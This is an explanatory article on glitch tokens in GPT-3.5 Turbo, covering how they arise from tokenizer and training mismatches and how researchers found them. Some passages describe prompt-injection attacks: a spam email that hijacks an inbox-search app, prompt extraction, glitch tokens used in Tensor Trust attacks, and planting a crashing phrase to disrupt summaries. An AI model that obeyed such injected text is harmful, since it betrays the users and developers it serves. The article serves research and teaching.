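# Glitch tokens in GPT-3.5 Turbo and their use in attacks on language models

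## What are glitch tokens and prompt injection?

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that the model cannot handle properly. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read and write text in tokens, each of which stands for a word, part of a word or a symbol. Almost all tokens work as intended, but when asked to repeat a glitch token, the model returns another word, an empty message or nonsense. In 2023 volunteers found dozens of glitch tokens in OpenAI's model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Players of an online game then used one of them in prompt injection, an attack that makes a model act against the instructions of the application's developer.

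In *SmartyHeaderCode*, Yedidia (2023) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to repeat the string "SmartyHeaderCode" exactly, and the model replied "AndHashCode". The temperature was 0, a setting at which the model nearly always writes its most probable answer. For "APolynomial" the model wrote "A polynomial", but for "HelloAPolynomial" it wrote only "Hello". One reader who tried the same model could not reproduce the failures on "SmartyHeaderCode" and "APolynomial", but did see it fail on " davidjl". Fell (2023), in *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens*, listed tokens for which the reply was often empty or stopped where the token should have appeared.

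### How text becomes tokens

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first turns text into numbers. It cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its position in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The tokenizer of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, turns "Hello world!" into three tokens with the numbers 15496, 995 and 0. The second token includes the space before "world". Many glitch tokens also begin with a space, which is why they are printed with one.

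The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE). According to Columbia University's *COMS 4705* course notes, BPE repeatedly encodes a body of text with the current vocabulary, finds the pair of adjacent tokens that occurs most often, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token.

Suppose a toy text reads "karp karp karp karp cart carp", where "karp" is the name of a very active forum user. The vocabulary starts with the letters k, a, r, p, c and t, and the count ignores spaces to keep the example small.

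| Merge | Counts of neighbouring pairs | New token | The text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a+r 6, r+p 5, k+a 4, c+a 2, r+t 1 | ar | k·ar·p (four times), c·ar·t, c·ar·p |
| 2 | ar+p 5, k+ar 4, c+ar 2, ar+t 1 | arp | k·arp (four times), c·ar·t, c·arp |
| 3 | k+arp 4, c+ar 1, ar+t 1, c+arp 1 | karp | karp (four times), c·ar·t, c·arp |

Three merges reduce the text from 24 tokens to 9. The username is now a single token, only because it was frequent, while the ordinary word "cart" still takes three. The tokenizer can also split words that never occurred in the text by applying the same merges in order, so "tarp" becomes t and arp.

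The entry "arp" also stays in the vocabulary after the third merge, although "carp" is now the only word in the text that uses it. Something similar probably explains why three failing tokens in Fell's list have consecutive numbers: "useRal" (89471), "useRalative" (89472) and "useRalativeImagePath" (89473). Fell did not know why such triplets existed, but they look like successive merges that built one long, misspelt name from program code.

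Real vocabularies come from the same loop, run for far longer on far more text. The documentation of *tiktoken*, OpenAI's tokenizer software, says that a token averages about four bytes of text, or roughly four English letters. It gives the example of "encoding", which BPE will often split into "encod" and "ing", exposing the model to the common ending "ing" in many different words. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 share a tokenizer called cl100k_base, according to OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken*. Its vocabulary has just over 100,000 entries, about twice as many as the older one used by GPT-2 and GPT-3. A string can be a single token in one vocabulary and several in another. " SolidGoldMagikarp", the best-known glitch token of the older models, splits into " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp" in cl100k_base. All five are common, and the newer models repeat the string without trouble.

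Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, and they may build it on different text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes the tokenizer as a separate component that typically learns its merges from a smaller dataset, ideally one that resembles the model's training text. If someone drops the forum pages from the toy example before training begins, "karp" stays in the vocabulary but the model is never trained on it. Tokens that appear rarely or never in the training text are called under-trained, and this mismatch between the tokenizer's text and the model's is the main explanation for glitch tokens.

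### From tokens to the next word

For each token, the model stores an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in the model's input. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example input "Jack is a boy, Jane is a". The model looks up the embedding of each token in this input and passes the embeddings through its layers. At the last position, the layers produce another list of numbers, h, which the model uses to predict the next token.

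A second table holds an output vector for every token. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of h with its output vector, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If h is (2, 1), the output vector of "girl" is (3, 0) and that of "boat" is (1, 1), then "girl" scores 6 and "boat" scores 3. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results for the whole vocabulary. With only these two candidates, "girl" would get about 95% and "boat" about 5%. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

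Copying a token therefore depends on both tables. The embedding has to identify the token to the model, and the output vector has to give that token a high enough score for the model to produce it. Some models have "tied" embeddings, meaning that they use one table for both purposes, while others use two.

### What counts as a glitch token

In the narrow sense, a glitch token is a token on which a model fails simple tasks such as repeating it. Fell reserved "unspeakable" for tokens that the model has difficulty writing even on request. Some researchers use a much broader definition. Li and colleagues tested whether a model could repeat each token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and give its length in characters. The glitch score is the negative of the number of tasks passed, so a token that passes all three scores −3. Any token scoring −2 or above counts as a glitch token, so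 one failure is enough.

That definition is broad, since models find spelling hard even when they can copy a token. Yedidia found many tokens from program code, such as "edTextBox", that GPT models could generally repeat but did not reliably spell. The choice of definition greatly affects the totals. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied the three tasks to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and classed 22,026 of its 128,256 tokens, about 17%, as glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo studied the closely related Llama3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. They tested the 2,540 most suspicious tokens on repetition alone and confirmed 556, counting a token only if the model gave it a probability below 1% after a prompt designed to make it very likely. The two models are not identical and the second search was not exhaustive, but most of the gap surely comes from what each team counted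 as a glitch token.

Special tokens have reserved functions, such as marking the end of a message, and developers add them to the vocabulary by hand, outside the merging process. A glitch token, by contrast, entered the vocabulary as ordinary text and was supposed to work like any other token. Rarity alone does not separate the two groups, because some special tokens are held in reserve and appear in no training text.

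Most rare words are not glitch tokens, because the tokenizer splits them into several familiar pieces, as it did with "tarp" above. Li and colleagues show that a single space can make the difference, using a question to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, about the game studio Nitrome. With a space before the name, the tokenizer produced "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered sensibly. Without the space, "TheNitrome" became one token, and the model wrote about curry dishes.

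The name "glitch token" has also spread to text that is not a single token. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, who collected the first such tokens in older GPT models in January 2023, mostly called them "weird tokens". By the time they wrote *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology*, people online were already using "glitch", "forbidden", "unspeakable" and "cursed". Press reports, such as Landymore's *Entering These “Unspeakable” Words Breaks ChatGPT*, called them "keywords" and "forbidden phrases". Such wording makes it easy to call any text that trips up a chatbot a glitch token.

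Long strings of normal tokens can also cause failures. Yedidia built one for GPT-2 by choosing, at every step, the least probable next token that was not itself anomalous. GPT-2 garbled this string when copying it, but copied an equally long string of random letters perfectly. This was one string on one small model, and Yedidia's attempts to find something comparable for GPT-4 mostly failed. A better name for such strings, "glitch phrases", comes from the discussion under Fell's post. The failure comes from the combination of tokens, so deleting an entry from the vocabulary would not fix it.

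### Messages and prompt injection

Earlier GPT models took plain text as input, while GPT-3.5 Turbo takes a sequence of messages. The application's developer writes the system message, which contains instructions for the model. The user message contains what the user typed, and the assistant message contains the model's reply. Microsoft's documentation page *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* explains that OpenAI trained the model on special tokens that mark where each part begins and ends. The model still receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. It gives weight to the system message because of its training, and no separate mechanism enforces that priority.

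Prompt injection is input from a user or a third party that makes a model act against the instructions of whoever built the application. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an app that searches an inbox. The app pastes the user's last 100 emails into a prompt, adds the search query, and asks the model to summarise the three emails that fit best. A spammer sends the user an email telling the model to list that email first in every search. If the model complies, a user searching for an invoice finds an advertisement at the top. The spammer can do this without access to the app because the emails arrive in the same stream of tokens as the developer's request. OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in June 2023, when it warned that untrusted data from a tool's output can instruct a model to perform unintended actions.

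The spammer's trick is prompt hijacking, which overrides the developer's instructions. A user of the same app who wanted to copy the product might instead use prompt extraction, entering a query that makes the model reveal its prompt. Toyer and colleagues use both terms for the attacks they collected from Tensor Trust, the online game in which players added the glitch token "artisanlib" to their attacks. A glitch token contains no instruction, so it can only contribute to an attack alongside other text.

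### GPT-3.5 Turbo and its snapshots

OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers on 1 March 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* described it as the same model that ran in ChatGPT, at a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models. An API lets other programs send requests to a model. Developers could request "gpt-3.5-turbo" and get whichever version OpenAI then recommended, or they could request a snapshot, a version whose name ended with a month and day. OpenAI promised not to change a snapshot in ways that would affect its outputs. The dates below for the main snapshots come largely from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of model retirements.

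| Snapshot | Released | Shutdown date set by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 1 March 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 13 June 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 6 November 2023 | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | January 2024 | 23 October 2026 |

Now that the last of these dates has passed, outsiders can no longer rerun the 2023 experiments through the ordinary API and must rely on the published records.

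Those records cover different snapshots of the model. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) called the June release the first update to the model, so Yedidia's test in the spring and Fell's API checks in May must have run on the March snapshot. Tensor Trust ran on the June snapshot, which OpenAI had advertised as following the system message more reliably.

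## How were glitch tokens found in GPT-3.5 Turbo?

The search began with older models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone could download. In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, developing a way to generate prompts that lead a model to a chosen output. Their method relied on tokens with related meanings having similar embeddings. While studying this relationship, they clustered the vocabulary that GPT-2 shares with GPT-J, an independent open model.

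### Odd tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe grouping tokens with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each token to the nearest of several centre points, moves each centre to the average position of its tokens, and repeats until the clusters settle. They then looked up the token closest to each centre to see what the cluster was about. The same few strings kept turning up, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These strings were unrelated to the clusters' themes, and most of them belonged to other clusters.

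Many of these tokens had embeddings close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, though Rumbelow and Watkins had at first wrongly guessed that they had the smallest embeddings. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.063 from that average, while the typical token was about 1.0 away. Rumbelow and Watkins, in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, found the same pattern in the smallest GPT-2 model but the reverse in the largest, GPT2-xl, where the odd tokens were among the farthest from the average. An unusual distance from the average was therefore a useful clue, but whether that distance was unusually small or large depended on the model.

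Rumbelow and Watkins learned little about the strings from a web search, so they asked ChatGPT, which repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". ChatGPT was poorly suited to these tests because it had no temperature setting and its behavior changed from day to day. It repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers", then as "406" a couple of weeks later, and after that it stalled at the opening quotation mark. Rumbelow and Watkins moved to davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, and tried twelve wordings of the same request at temperature 0. The model insulted the user (it answered "You're a jerk." when asked to repeat "StreamerBot"), evaded the request ("I can't hear you"), or substituted unrelated words.

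Rumbelow and Watkins then asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and automatically discarded those it repeated correctly, ignoring differences in capitalization and quotation marks. They gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which narrowed the set to 374. They classed 133 of these as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused", but acknowledged that the line between the two groups was fuzzy. The merely confused tokens are often pieces of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website" but could produce with a little help.

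GPT-2 and GPT-J had not been trained to follow instructions and almost never repeated an odd token on request, so Rumbelow and Watkins used a different test. They showed each model three examples of a string copied exactly, then gave it a fourth string to copy. They tested 85 odd tokens and, for comparison, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

| Model | Odd tokens copied (of 85) | English words copied (of 100) | Nonsense strings copied (of 100) |
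|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 (21%) | 82 | 89 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 (51%) | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 (20%) | 100 | 100 |

GPT-J shows the clearest contrast, copying all 200 comparison strings but failing on four-fifths of the odd tokens. The nonsense strings were presumably at least as unfamiliar as "EStreamFrame", but the tokenizer splits them into common pieces. GPT2-small's result is harder to interpret because it also missed 18 of the 100 ordinary words, so some of its failures must be due to generally poor copying. Size does not explain the differences between models, since GPT-J has four times as many parameters as GPT2-xl but copied far fewer of the odd tokens. In a later test, Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as an under-trained token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although the two share a vocabulary. The percentages cover 85 tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins had picked because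 they were odd, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such tokens are.

### Searching without the weights

On 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note to their first post saying that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched. The GPT-3 models on OpenAI's website still failed on the same strings. OpenAI may have only switched ChatGPT to a newer model, without repairing anything. Yedidia later pointed out that the newer models' tokenizer splits almost all of the old glitch tokens, so such a switch would have looked like a patch to users.

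OpenAI published the vocabulary of that tokenizer, cl100k_base, as a downloadable file. It did not publish the embeddings of GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, so outsiders could not look for tokens with unusual embeddings. They could only take strings from the file, ask the model to repeat them and compare the reply with the original.

Yedidia started with tokens 98,000 to 99,999, at the end of the vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding adds frequent pairs first, so late entries tend to be longer, rarer and stranger. Yedidia tested only tokens made of Roman letters and spaces, because punctuation can make a model misread where a quoted string starts and stops, and a failure of that kind would not be evidence about the token. Yedidia mainly asked the model either to repeat the token, or a longer string containing it, or to write out its letters separated by hyphens. Spelling is much harder because it requires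 information about which letters make up the token, whereas copying only requires reproducing something already in the prompt.

The only unspeakable tokens in this range were "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and " davidjl". GPT-4 mostly responded as though the token were missing from the prompt, while GPT-3.5 more often invented something. Yedidia also found many milder cases, including the misspelt names from program code and word endings such as "innitus" and "ournemouth". GPT-3.5 occasionally got the word endings wrong, but GPT-4 nearly always repeated them correctly.

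Of the three, " davidjl" is the best supported by other people's work. It was already a glitch token in the older vocabulary. Willison (2023) noted in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string “ davidjl”* that GPT-4 read it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Li and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated it as "justice". They ran each of their tests five times through the API at temperature 0. Willison gives the token's number as 23282, which is its number in the GPT-2 vocabulary. In cl100k_base, it is one of the 2,000 tokens that Yedidia searched.

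### Fell's search of 28,000 tokens

Fell's search grew out of the comments under Yedidia's post. Fell first tested tokens 96,000 to 97,999, about 20 per prompt, and then worked down to 86,000. Another reader pointed out that " petertodd", one of the strangest tokens in the older models, was number 37,444 of about 50,000, only three quarters of the way through the list. If the new vocabulary had a similar layout, glitch tokens might also appear well before the end. Fell therefore ran the full search on tokens 70,000 to 97,999, using the free version of ChatGPT as it stood on 9 May 2023.

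A short script took the tokens from OpenAI's file and wrote prompts asking ChatGPT to repeat lists of them. It put each token on its own line, because the tokenizer might otherwise have joined its letters to a neighbour's and produced a different token. Fell tried lists of 20 to 400 tokens and chose 200, which divided the whole range into 140 lists. Another script compared each reply with the original list, ignoring spaces and line breaks, and reported any tokens missing from the reply.

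Fell then examined each missing token separately, asking ChatGPT to repeat it in two separate conversations. Fell also asked ChatGPT to spell the token and explain its meaning. Tokens made entirely of spaces or punctuation were excluded from the start because ChatGPT tended to drop or alter them in any list. Fell also left out most word endings, which were very common and behaved predictably.

In the last step, Fell used OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out the models that developers use, to ask gpt-3.5-turbo to repeat each of the worst tokens ten times at temperature 0. Fell marked the tokens whose replies varied. " ForCanBeConverted" produced a different message every time, while "ablytyped" took several tries to produce even slightly different wording. Variation is only a hint that something is wrong with a token because, as a reader reminded Fell, temperature 0 does not guarantee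 identical replies. Rumbelow and Watkins, who had seen the same variation in GPT-3, guessed that small rounding errors determine which token is chosen when several have almost equal scores.

### What the list contains

Fell sorted the results into four categories, adapted from Yedidia's:

- **Word suffixes** are fragments that ChatGPT completes to a whole word. It turned "oralType" into "TemporalType". Fell lists six as examples.
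- **Glitched spelling** tokens come back intact when ChatGPT has to repeat them, but it spells them in many different ways. The eight listed include "VertexUvs" and "JSGlobalScope".
- **Unspeakable** tokens are the ones behind the blank and cut-off replies. Sometimes ChatGPT also gets stuck in a loop. There are 38, including "BundleOrNil", "CppGuid" and " HinderedRotor".
- **"Polysemantic"** tokens are also unspeakable, but ChatGPT takes them for a different word each time, even when the prompt is the same. There are 11, including " ForCanBeConverted", " YYSTACK" and " JSBracketAccess".

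Fell conceded that the term "polysemantic", which normally means having several meanings, was overloaded. ChatGPT seems to give these tokens a new meaning each time, rather than choosing among several settled ones. One reader asked it to copy a sentence in which "ablytyped" followed the words "Luke Skywalker is", all run together, and it replaced the token with "PlainOldData". When the reader asked it to put spaces into a phrase containing " EnumerableStream", another polysemantic token, it answered "Luke Skywalker is ably typed". It may have taken the words from the earlier message, but if so, it had evidently recovered the spelling of a token it had just failed to copy.

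Only the last two categories fit the narrow definition of a glitch token. Together they contain 49 tokens, or 0.175% of the 28,000 that Fell searched. Yedidia's rate was similar, at three in 2,000 (0.15%), but with so few tokens the agreement could easily be chance.

| Token numbers | Searched by | Glitch tokens listed | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000–79,999 | Fell | 21 | 2.1 |
| 80,000–89,999 | Fell | 21 | 2.1 |
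| 90,000–97,999 | Fell | 7 | 0.9 |
| 98,000–99,999 | Yedidia | 3 | 1.5 |

Fell thought the rate of discovery had, if anything, risen as the search moved to lower token numbers, and the list supports this, at least down to 80,000. Later tokens were no more likely to fail, though they may look stranger. Neither search covered tokens below 70,000, which make up most of the vocabulary, so 52 is a minimum for GPT-3.5 Turbo and a poor basis for estimating the total.

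The token "artisanlib" is number 81259, in the unspeakable group. Fell's list does not distinguish it from the other 37, and it became well known later because players used it in their attacks in Tensor Trust.

### An error in place of a reply

Three consecutive tokens from Fell's list, "useRal", "useRalative" and "useRalativeImagePath", attracted attention again in January 2024. Best of AI's *GPT-3.5 crashes when it thinks about useRalativeImagePath too much* (2024) summarises a blogger's discovery that GPT-3.5 consistently gave an error when asked to include a specific phrase in its answer, one with "useRal" several times between ordinary words. ChatGPT's reply broke off with an error message, and the API request failed with a server error. Either of the two longer tokens had the same effect. GPT-4 answered more normally, even though it uses the same tokenizer.

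This failure differs from the wrong words and blank messages of 2023 because the software around the model reported an error. The blogger guessed that GPT-3.5 had produced an invalid token. That would explain the error, but only OpenAI could have checked this.

The blogger also suggested that someone could put the phrase in a document to disrupt attempts to summarise it with GPT-3.5. In a trial on the blog post itself, ChatGPT began a summary and broke off when it came to quote the phrase. But this was a single trial, and the post was all about the phrase, so a summary could hardly leave it out. In a long report on another subject, ChatGPT might well skip the phrase and finish normally. Even when the trick works, whoever planted the phrase can stop the summary but not control its content.

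The Best of AI summary may be an accidental second trial. It incorrectly gives the three tokens as "rparr", "sarr" and "RalativePath", and it reduces the phrase to its one ordinary word. If a GPT-3.5 model wrote the summary, one would expect these mistakes, although other models make mistakes too.

### How far the search can be trusted

A token can go missing from a repeated list for reasons unrelated to the token. ChatGPT sometimes refused to repeat a list until Fell coaxed it, but a refusal is easy to notice and the prompt can be run again. Drift is harder to deal with, because once ChatGPT stops early or goes off into unrelated words, every remaining token in the list looks like a failure. This was more likely in long lists, so Fell kept to 200 tokens. The separate retests should have cleared most of the tokens that failed only because ChatGPT had drifted.

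Fell found that after repeated use of glitch tokens in one conversation, some ordinary tokens began to behave like glitch tokens too, which produced false positives during the search. The obvious remedy is to retest tokens in a fresh conversation, and the published list suggests that this made a difference. Of the 15 promising tokens Fell had earlier posted under Yedidia's article, nine appear in the final list as unspeakable or polysemantic, and two moved to the glitched spelling group. The other four, including "textTheme" and "BracketAccess", are missing, presumably because they turned out to be false positives. Yedidia's script also produced a fair number of false positives, and Yedidia recommended its output only as a starting point.

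ChatGPT failed to repeat four of the 38 unspeakable tokens (" PodsDummy", "lbrakk", " NUITKA" and "CanBeConverted") that gpt-3.5-turbo, the model developers used, repeated correctly at temperature 0. Fell called these four borderline members of the group. ChatGPT's settings were hidden, so the difference could have come from the temperature, the surrounding instructions or a slightly different version of the model. Without these four, Fell's count falls from 49 to 45.

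It is harder to assess how many glitch tokens the searches missed than how many tokens they wrongly flagged. Neither Yedidia nor Fell retested tokens that the model had repeated correctly once in a list of 200, and neither estimated how many glitch tokens they missed this way. They may have missed more because both excluded tokens made up only of symbols. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on the whole vocabulary, 80% of its failures to repeat a token fell into a class they call "random characters", in which the token consists only of symbols and the model answers with other symbols. Yedidia and Fell had good reason to exclude such tokens, since a model can easily make mistakes when repeating a string of quotation marks and brackets, and it is unclear how many of these failures show a problem with the token itself.

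The tokens on the list have generally behaved as glitch tokens in later tests. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to repeat "BundleOrNil", it returned only the stock phrase meant to introduce the answer. When they asked it to spell "PostalCodesNL", it wrote "N-O-V-E-M-B-E-R", though this is a spelling failure and would not count under the narrow definition.

Land and Bartolo found some of the same tokens by a different method. They took candidates from open models that use the cl100k_base vocabulary or an extension of it, where they could inspect the weights, and tested them on OpenAI's models. Their prompt asked the model to reformat a piece of Python code by putting each string in a list on its own line, unchanged, a format they had found avoided false positives more clearly than others. They also put a label in front of some of the strings, partly because models often drop a space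 after a quotation mark, even when the token is normal. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the candidates, which included " ForCanBeConverted", "$PostalCodesNL", "useRalative" and " typingsJapgolly". Fell had listed all four a year earlier. In some cases the model wrote a wrong string and then could not tell it apart from the original.

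## Why can a model not repeat some of its own tokens?

The main explanation is that a string was common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare or absent in the text used to train the model, as with "karp" in the toy example. Researchers can test this on open models, whose developers publish the weights and sometimes the training text.

GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo v1.7 7B are open models that use the same tokenizer. The developers of GPT-NeoX trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset, while the OLMo team reused the tokenizer and trained their model on different text. Land and Bartolo ran their repetition test on the 993 most suspicious tokens in each model and confirmed 10 as under-trained in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo. GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's tokenizer, likewise have more confirmed tokens (200 and 103) than the two GPT-2 models in the same study (49 and 67).

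Land and Bartolo also had counts of how often each token occurred in OLMo's training data. Rarer tokens tended to have smaller embeddings, across the whole range of frequencies. They then ran the repetition test on all 49,575 suitable tokens in the vocabulary. OLMo failed on only 191, and more than 90% of these were among the 2% of tokens whose embeddings looked most under-trained. So in OLMo at least, the tokens that fail are mostly those the model was barely trained on.

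### Where the strings came from

Many glitch tokens of the older models are the names of people who posted on r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per post. The token " davidjl" probably comes from the user davidjl123, who, according to Willison, made 163,477 posts there. OpenAI had good reason to drop posts that contain only a number from its training text. If it did so after building the tokenizer, the names would have stayed in the vocabulary but appeared rarely or never in the training text.

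*SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* traces many of the others to their sources. "quickShipAvailable" and a family of tokens ending in "InstoreAndOnline" come from the data behind a web shop's page for a dress. Ten tokens come from files of the game Kerbal Space Program, and several more come from Minecraft logs. Another group relates to the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons and includes サーティワン ("thirty-one"), apparently from a section of the game that advertised the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins.

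A single repetitive document can add tokens to a model's vocabulary, because byte-pair encoding counts how often a pair of tokens occurs, regardless of how many documents it occurs in. Land and Bartolo found examples in the text used to train the tokenizer of StarCoder2, an open model for program code, which its developers had published. Several long under-trained tokens came from one document that repeated dummy Latin to illustrate how long a Java variable name can be. Some others, which were names of Swiss German dialects, came from one file of solutions to a word game.

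Many of the strange strings in cl100k_base, the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 Turbo, come from program code and configuration files. "SmartyHeaderCode" appears in PHP files before a long string of random-looking digits and letters. "useRalativeImagePath" is a misspelt option in the configuration files of Katalon Studio, a program for automated software testing. The blogger who reported the "useRal" crash in January 2024 found the option in about 80,400 files on GitHub. Outside those files, they found only one mention from before GPT-3.5's training, a forum post pointing out the spelling mistake.

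The blogger guessed that OpenAI built the vocabulary from all the files on GitHub and later excluded XML files, the format of these settings, from the training text. That would produce the mismatch described above, but only OpenAI could confirm it. For most of the strings, too, the origin explains why they are in the vocabulary, but their absence from the training text is inferred from the way the model fails.

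### What training does to an unseen embedding

During training, the model predicts each next token in a text, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) derives these adjustments for the embeddings and output vectors of recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time. The argument also applies to current models.

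Let E be the embedding of some token. One training step replaces it with

(1 − ηλ) E − η G

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and G is the gradient, which measures how the prediction error would change if E changed. The term λ is the strength of weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a model's numbers slightly at each step. If the token is not in the input, changing its embedding cannot affect the prediction, so G is zero. Only the shrinking remains, and some developers do not apply it to embeddings at all.

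As an example with invented numbers, suppose a token starts with the random embedding (0.02, −0.01) and weight decay multiplies it by 0.9999 at every step. If the token never appears, its embedding is about (0.007, −0.004) after 10,000 steps, and after 100,000 steps both numbers are within a millionth of zero. Without weight decay, it would still be (0.02, −0.01). A token that does appear also receives corrections. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of (−4, 2), one appearance would move the starting embedding to (0.024, −0.012). Many thousands of such corrections give a common token a useful embedding.

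Land and Bartolo found both outcomes in open models. OLMo v1.7 applies weight decay to all embeddings, and those of its untrained tokens are close to zero. GPT-NeoX and the related Pythia models apply it only to weights in use at a given step, so unseen tokens keep small but non-zero embeddings. In either case, the model's layers receive inputs they were not trained to process. When the embeddings are almost zero, unseen tokens are also hard to tell apart, so the model has little information about which one it is being asked to repeat.

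### What training does to an unseen output vector

Output vectors change at every position, whether or not their tokens occur. Let V be a token's output vector, h the list of numbers that the layers produce at that position (the hidden state), and p the probability that the model gave the token. One step replaces V with

V − η (p − y) h

where y is 1 if the token really came next and 0 if it did not. For the correct token, p − y is negative, so V moves towards h and the token's score rises. For every other token, V moves away from h and the score falls.

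The table shows two steps for a vocabulary of three tokens, again with invented numbers. All three output vectors start at (0, 0), so each token has a probability of one third. The learning rate is 0.3.

| Token | Start | After "girl" was correct, with h = (2, 1) | After "boat" was correct, with h = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| girl | (0, 0) | (0.40, 0.20) | (0.21, −0.17) |
| boat | (0, 0) | (−0.20, −0.10) | (0.04, 0.39) |
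| karp | (0, 0) | (−0.20, −0.10) | (−0.26, −0.21) |

In the first step, the output vector of "girl" moves by 0.3 × 2/3 × (2, 1), which is (0.4, 0.2), and the other two move by half as much in the opposite direction. In the second step, the model gives "karp" a probability of about 19%, and its output vector moves by −0.3 × 0.19 × (1, 2). "Girl" and "boat" each get one push up and one push down, while "karp" only gets pushes down because it never occurs. These pushes shrink as its probability approaches zero, so its score in ordinary text becomes very low but does not fall without limit.

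Training updates the output vectors of all unseen tokens in almost the same way. Because hidden states vary from position to position, parts of these updates cancel out, and the remaining change points away from the average hidden state. Land and Bartolo therefore expected the output vectors of unseen tokens to share a direction, and they used this to find under-trained tokens in models with tied embeddings. They describe this as a working hypothesis about training, but one that predicts failures well.

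To copy a token, the model must overcome this low score. After many more experiments with GPT-3, Matthew Watkins (2023) withdrew, in *The “spelling miracle”*, the earlier claim that the model was unable to write glitch tokens. It could write all of them, but under most prompts it produced something else. Watkins described this as a mysterious "avoidance pressure". The update rule may explain this: the token starts with a very low score, and only some prompts raise it enough.

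### When one matrix does both jobs

In a model with tied embeddings, each token has a single vector, which training adjusts as both an input and an output vector. Press and Wolf showed that at each training step, almost every vector in the shared table changes only in its role as an output vector. An unseen token's vector in such a model does not keep its starting value, because updates that lower the token's predicted probability also change the vector.

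Measurements show that the output role has more influence on a tied table, which serves as both input and output. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After the best linear fit between the tables, the tied vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output vectors and 0.53 with its input embeddings (1 would mean identical directions). The two versions used different releases of the training data, but comparing GPT-Neo (tied) with Pythia (untied) gave the same ordering. The paper also found that adjustments from the output side were much larger early in training, and that scaling up those from the input side reduced the imbalance.

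None of this work was about glitch tokens, but it implies that when a tied model reads an unseen token, it receives a vector shaped almost entirely by the token never having been the right answer. Other unseen tokens have similar vectors, so the model again has trouble telling them apart.

Tying does not explain all the distances that Rumbelow and Watkins measured. GPT-J is untied, and its odd tokens were close to the average embedding, as expected if they had shrunk towards zero. But the smallest and largest GPT-2 models are both tied and showed opposite patterns.

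### Leftover fragments

Leftover merges, like "arp" in the toy example, can also explain why "useRal", "useRalative" and "useRalativeImagePath" have consecutive numbers. Suppose "useRal" enters the vocabulary because its two halves appear side by side 50,000 times (an invented figure), more often than any other pair. If "ative" follows every time, the pair "useRal" and "ative" also appears 50,000 times. No other pair can be more frequent, so unless there is a tie, "useRalative" is the next token. The same reasoning explains why "useRalativeImagePath" follows it.

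Once the longest token exists, the tokenizer uses it wherever the full name appears. The token "useRal" then appears in training only when somebody writes it without the rest, which hardly anyone does. Shorter fragments can therefore go untrained even when the training text contains the full name many times. But GPT-3.5 also failed on "useRalativeImagePath", which is the full name rather than a leftover fragment. The missing configuration files are still the most likely explanation for that failure.

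Fragments of ordinary words can fail in the same way. Tang and colleagues found that the model Qwen3.8-27B passed their three tests on "Infrastructure" but not on "rastructure", a fragment used to build it. The tests include spelling and length, so the fragment may not be a glitch token in the narrow sense. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a search for " practition" in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text. The token appeared only 13 times, mostly in misspellings and words broken across lines, and it behaved as a glitch token in GPT-2. More frequent fragments such as " volunte" worked normally.

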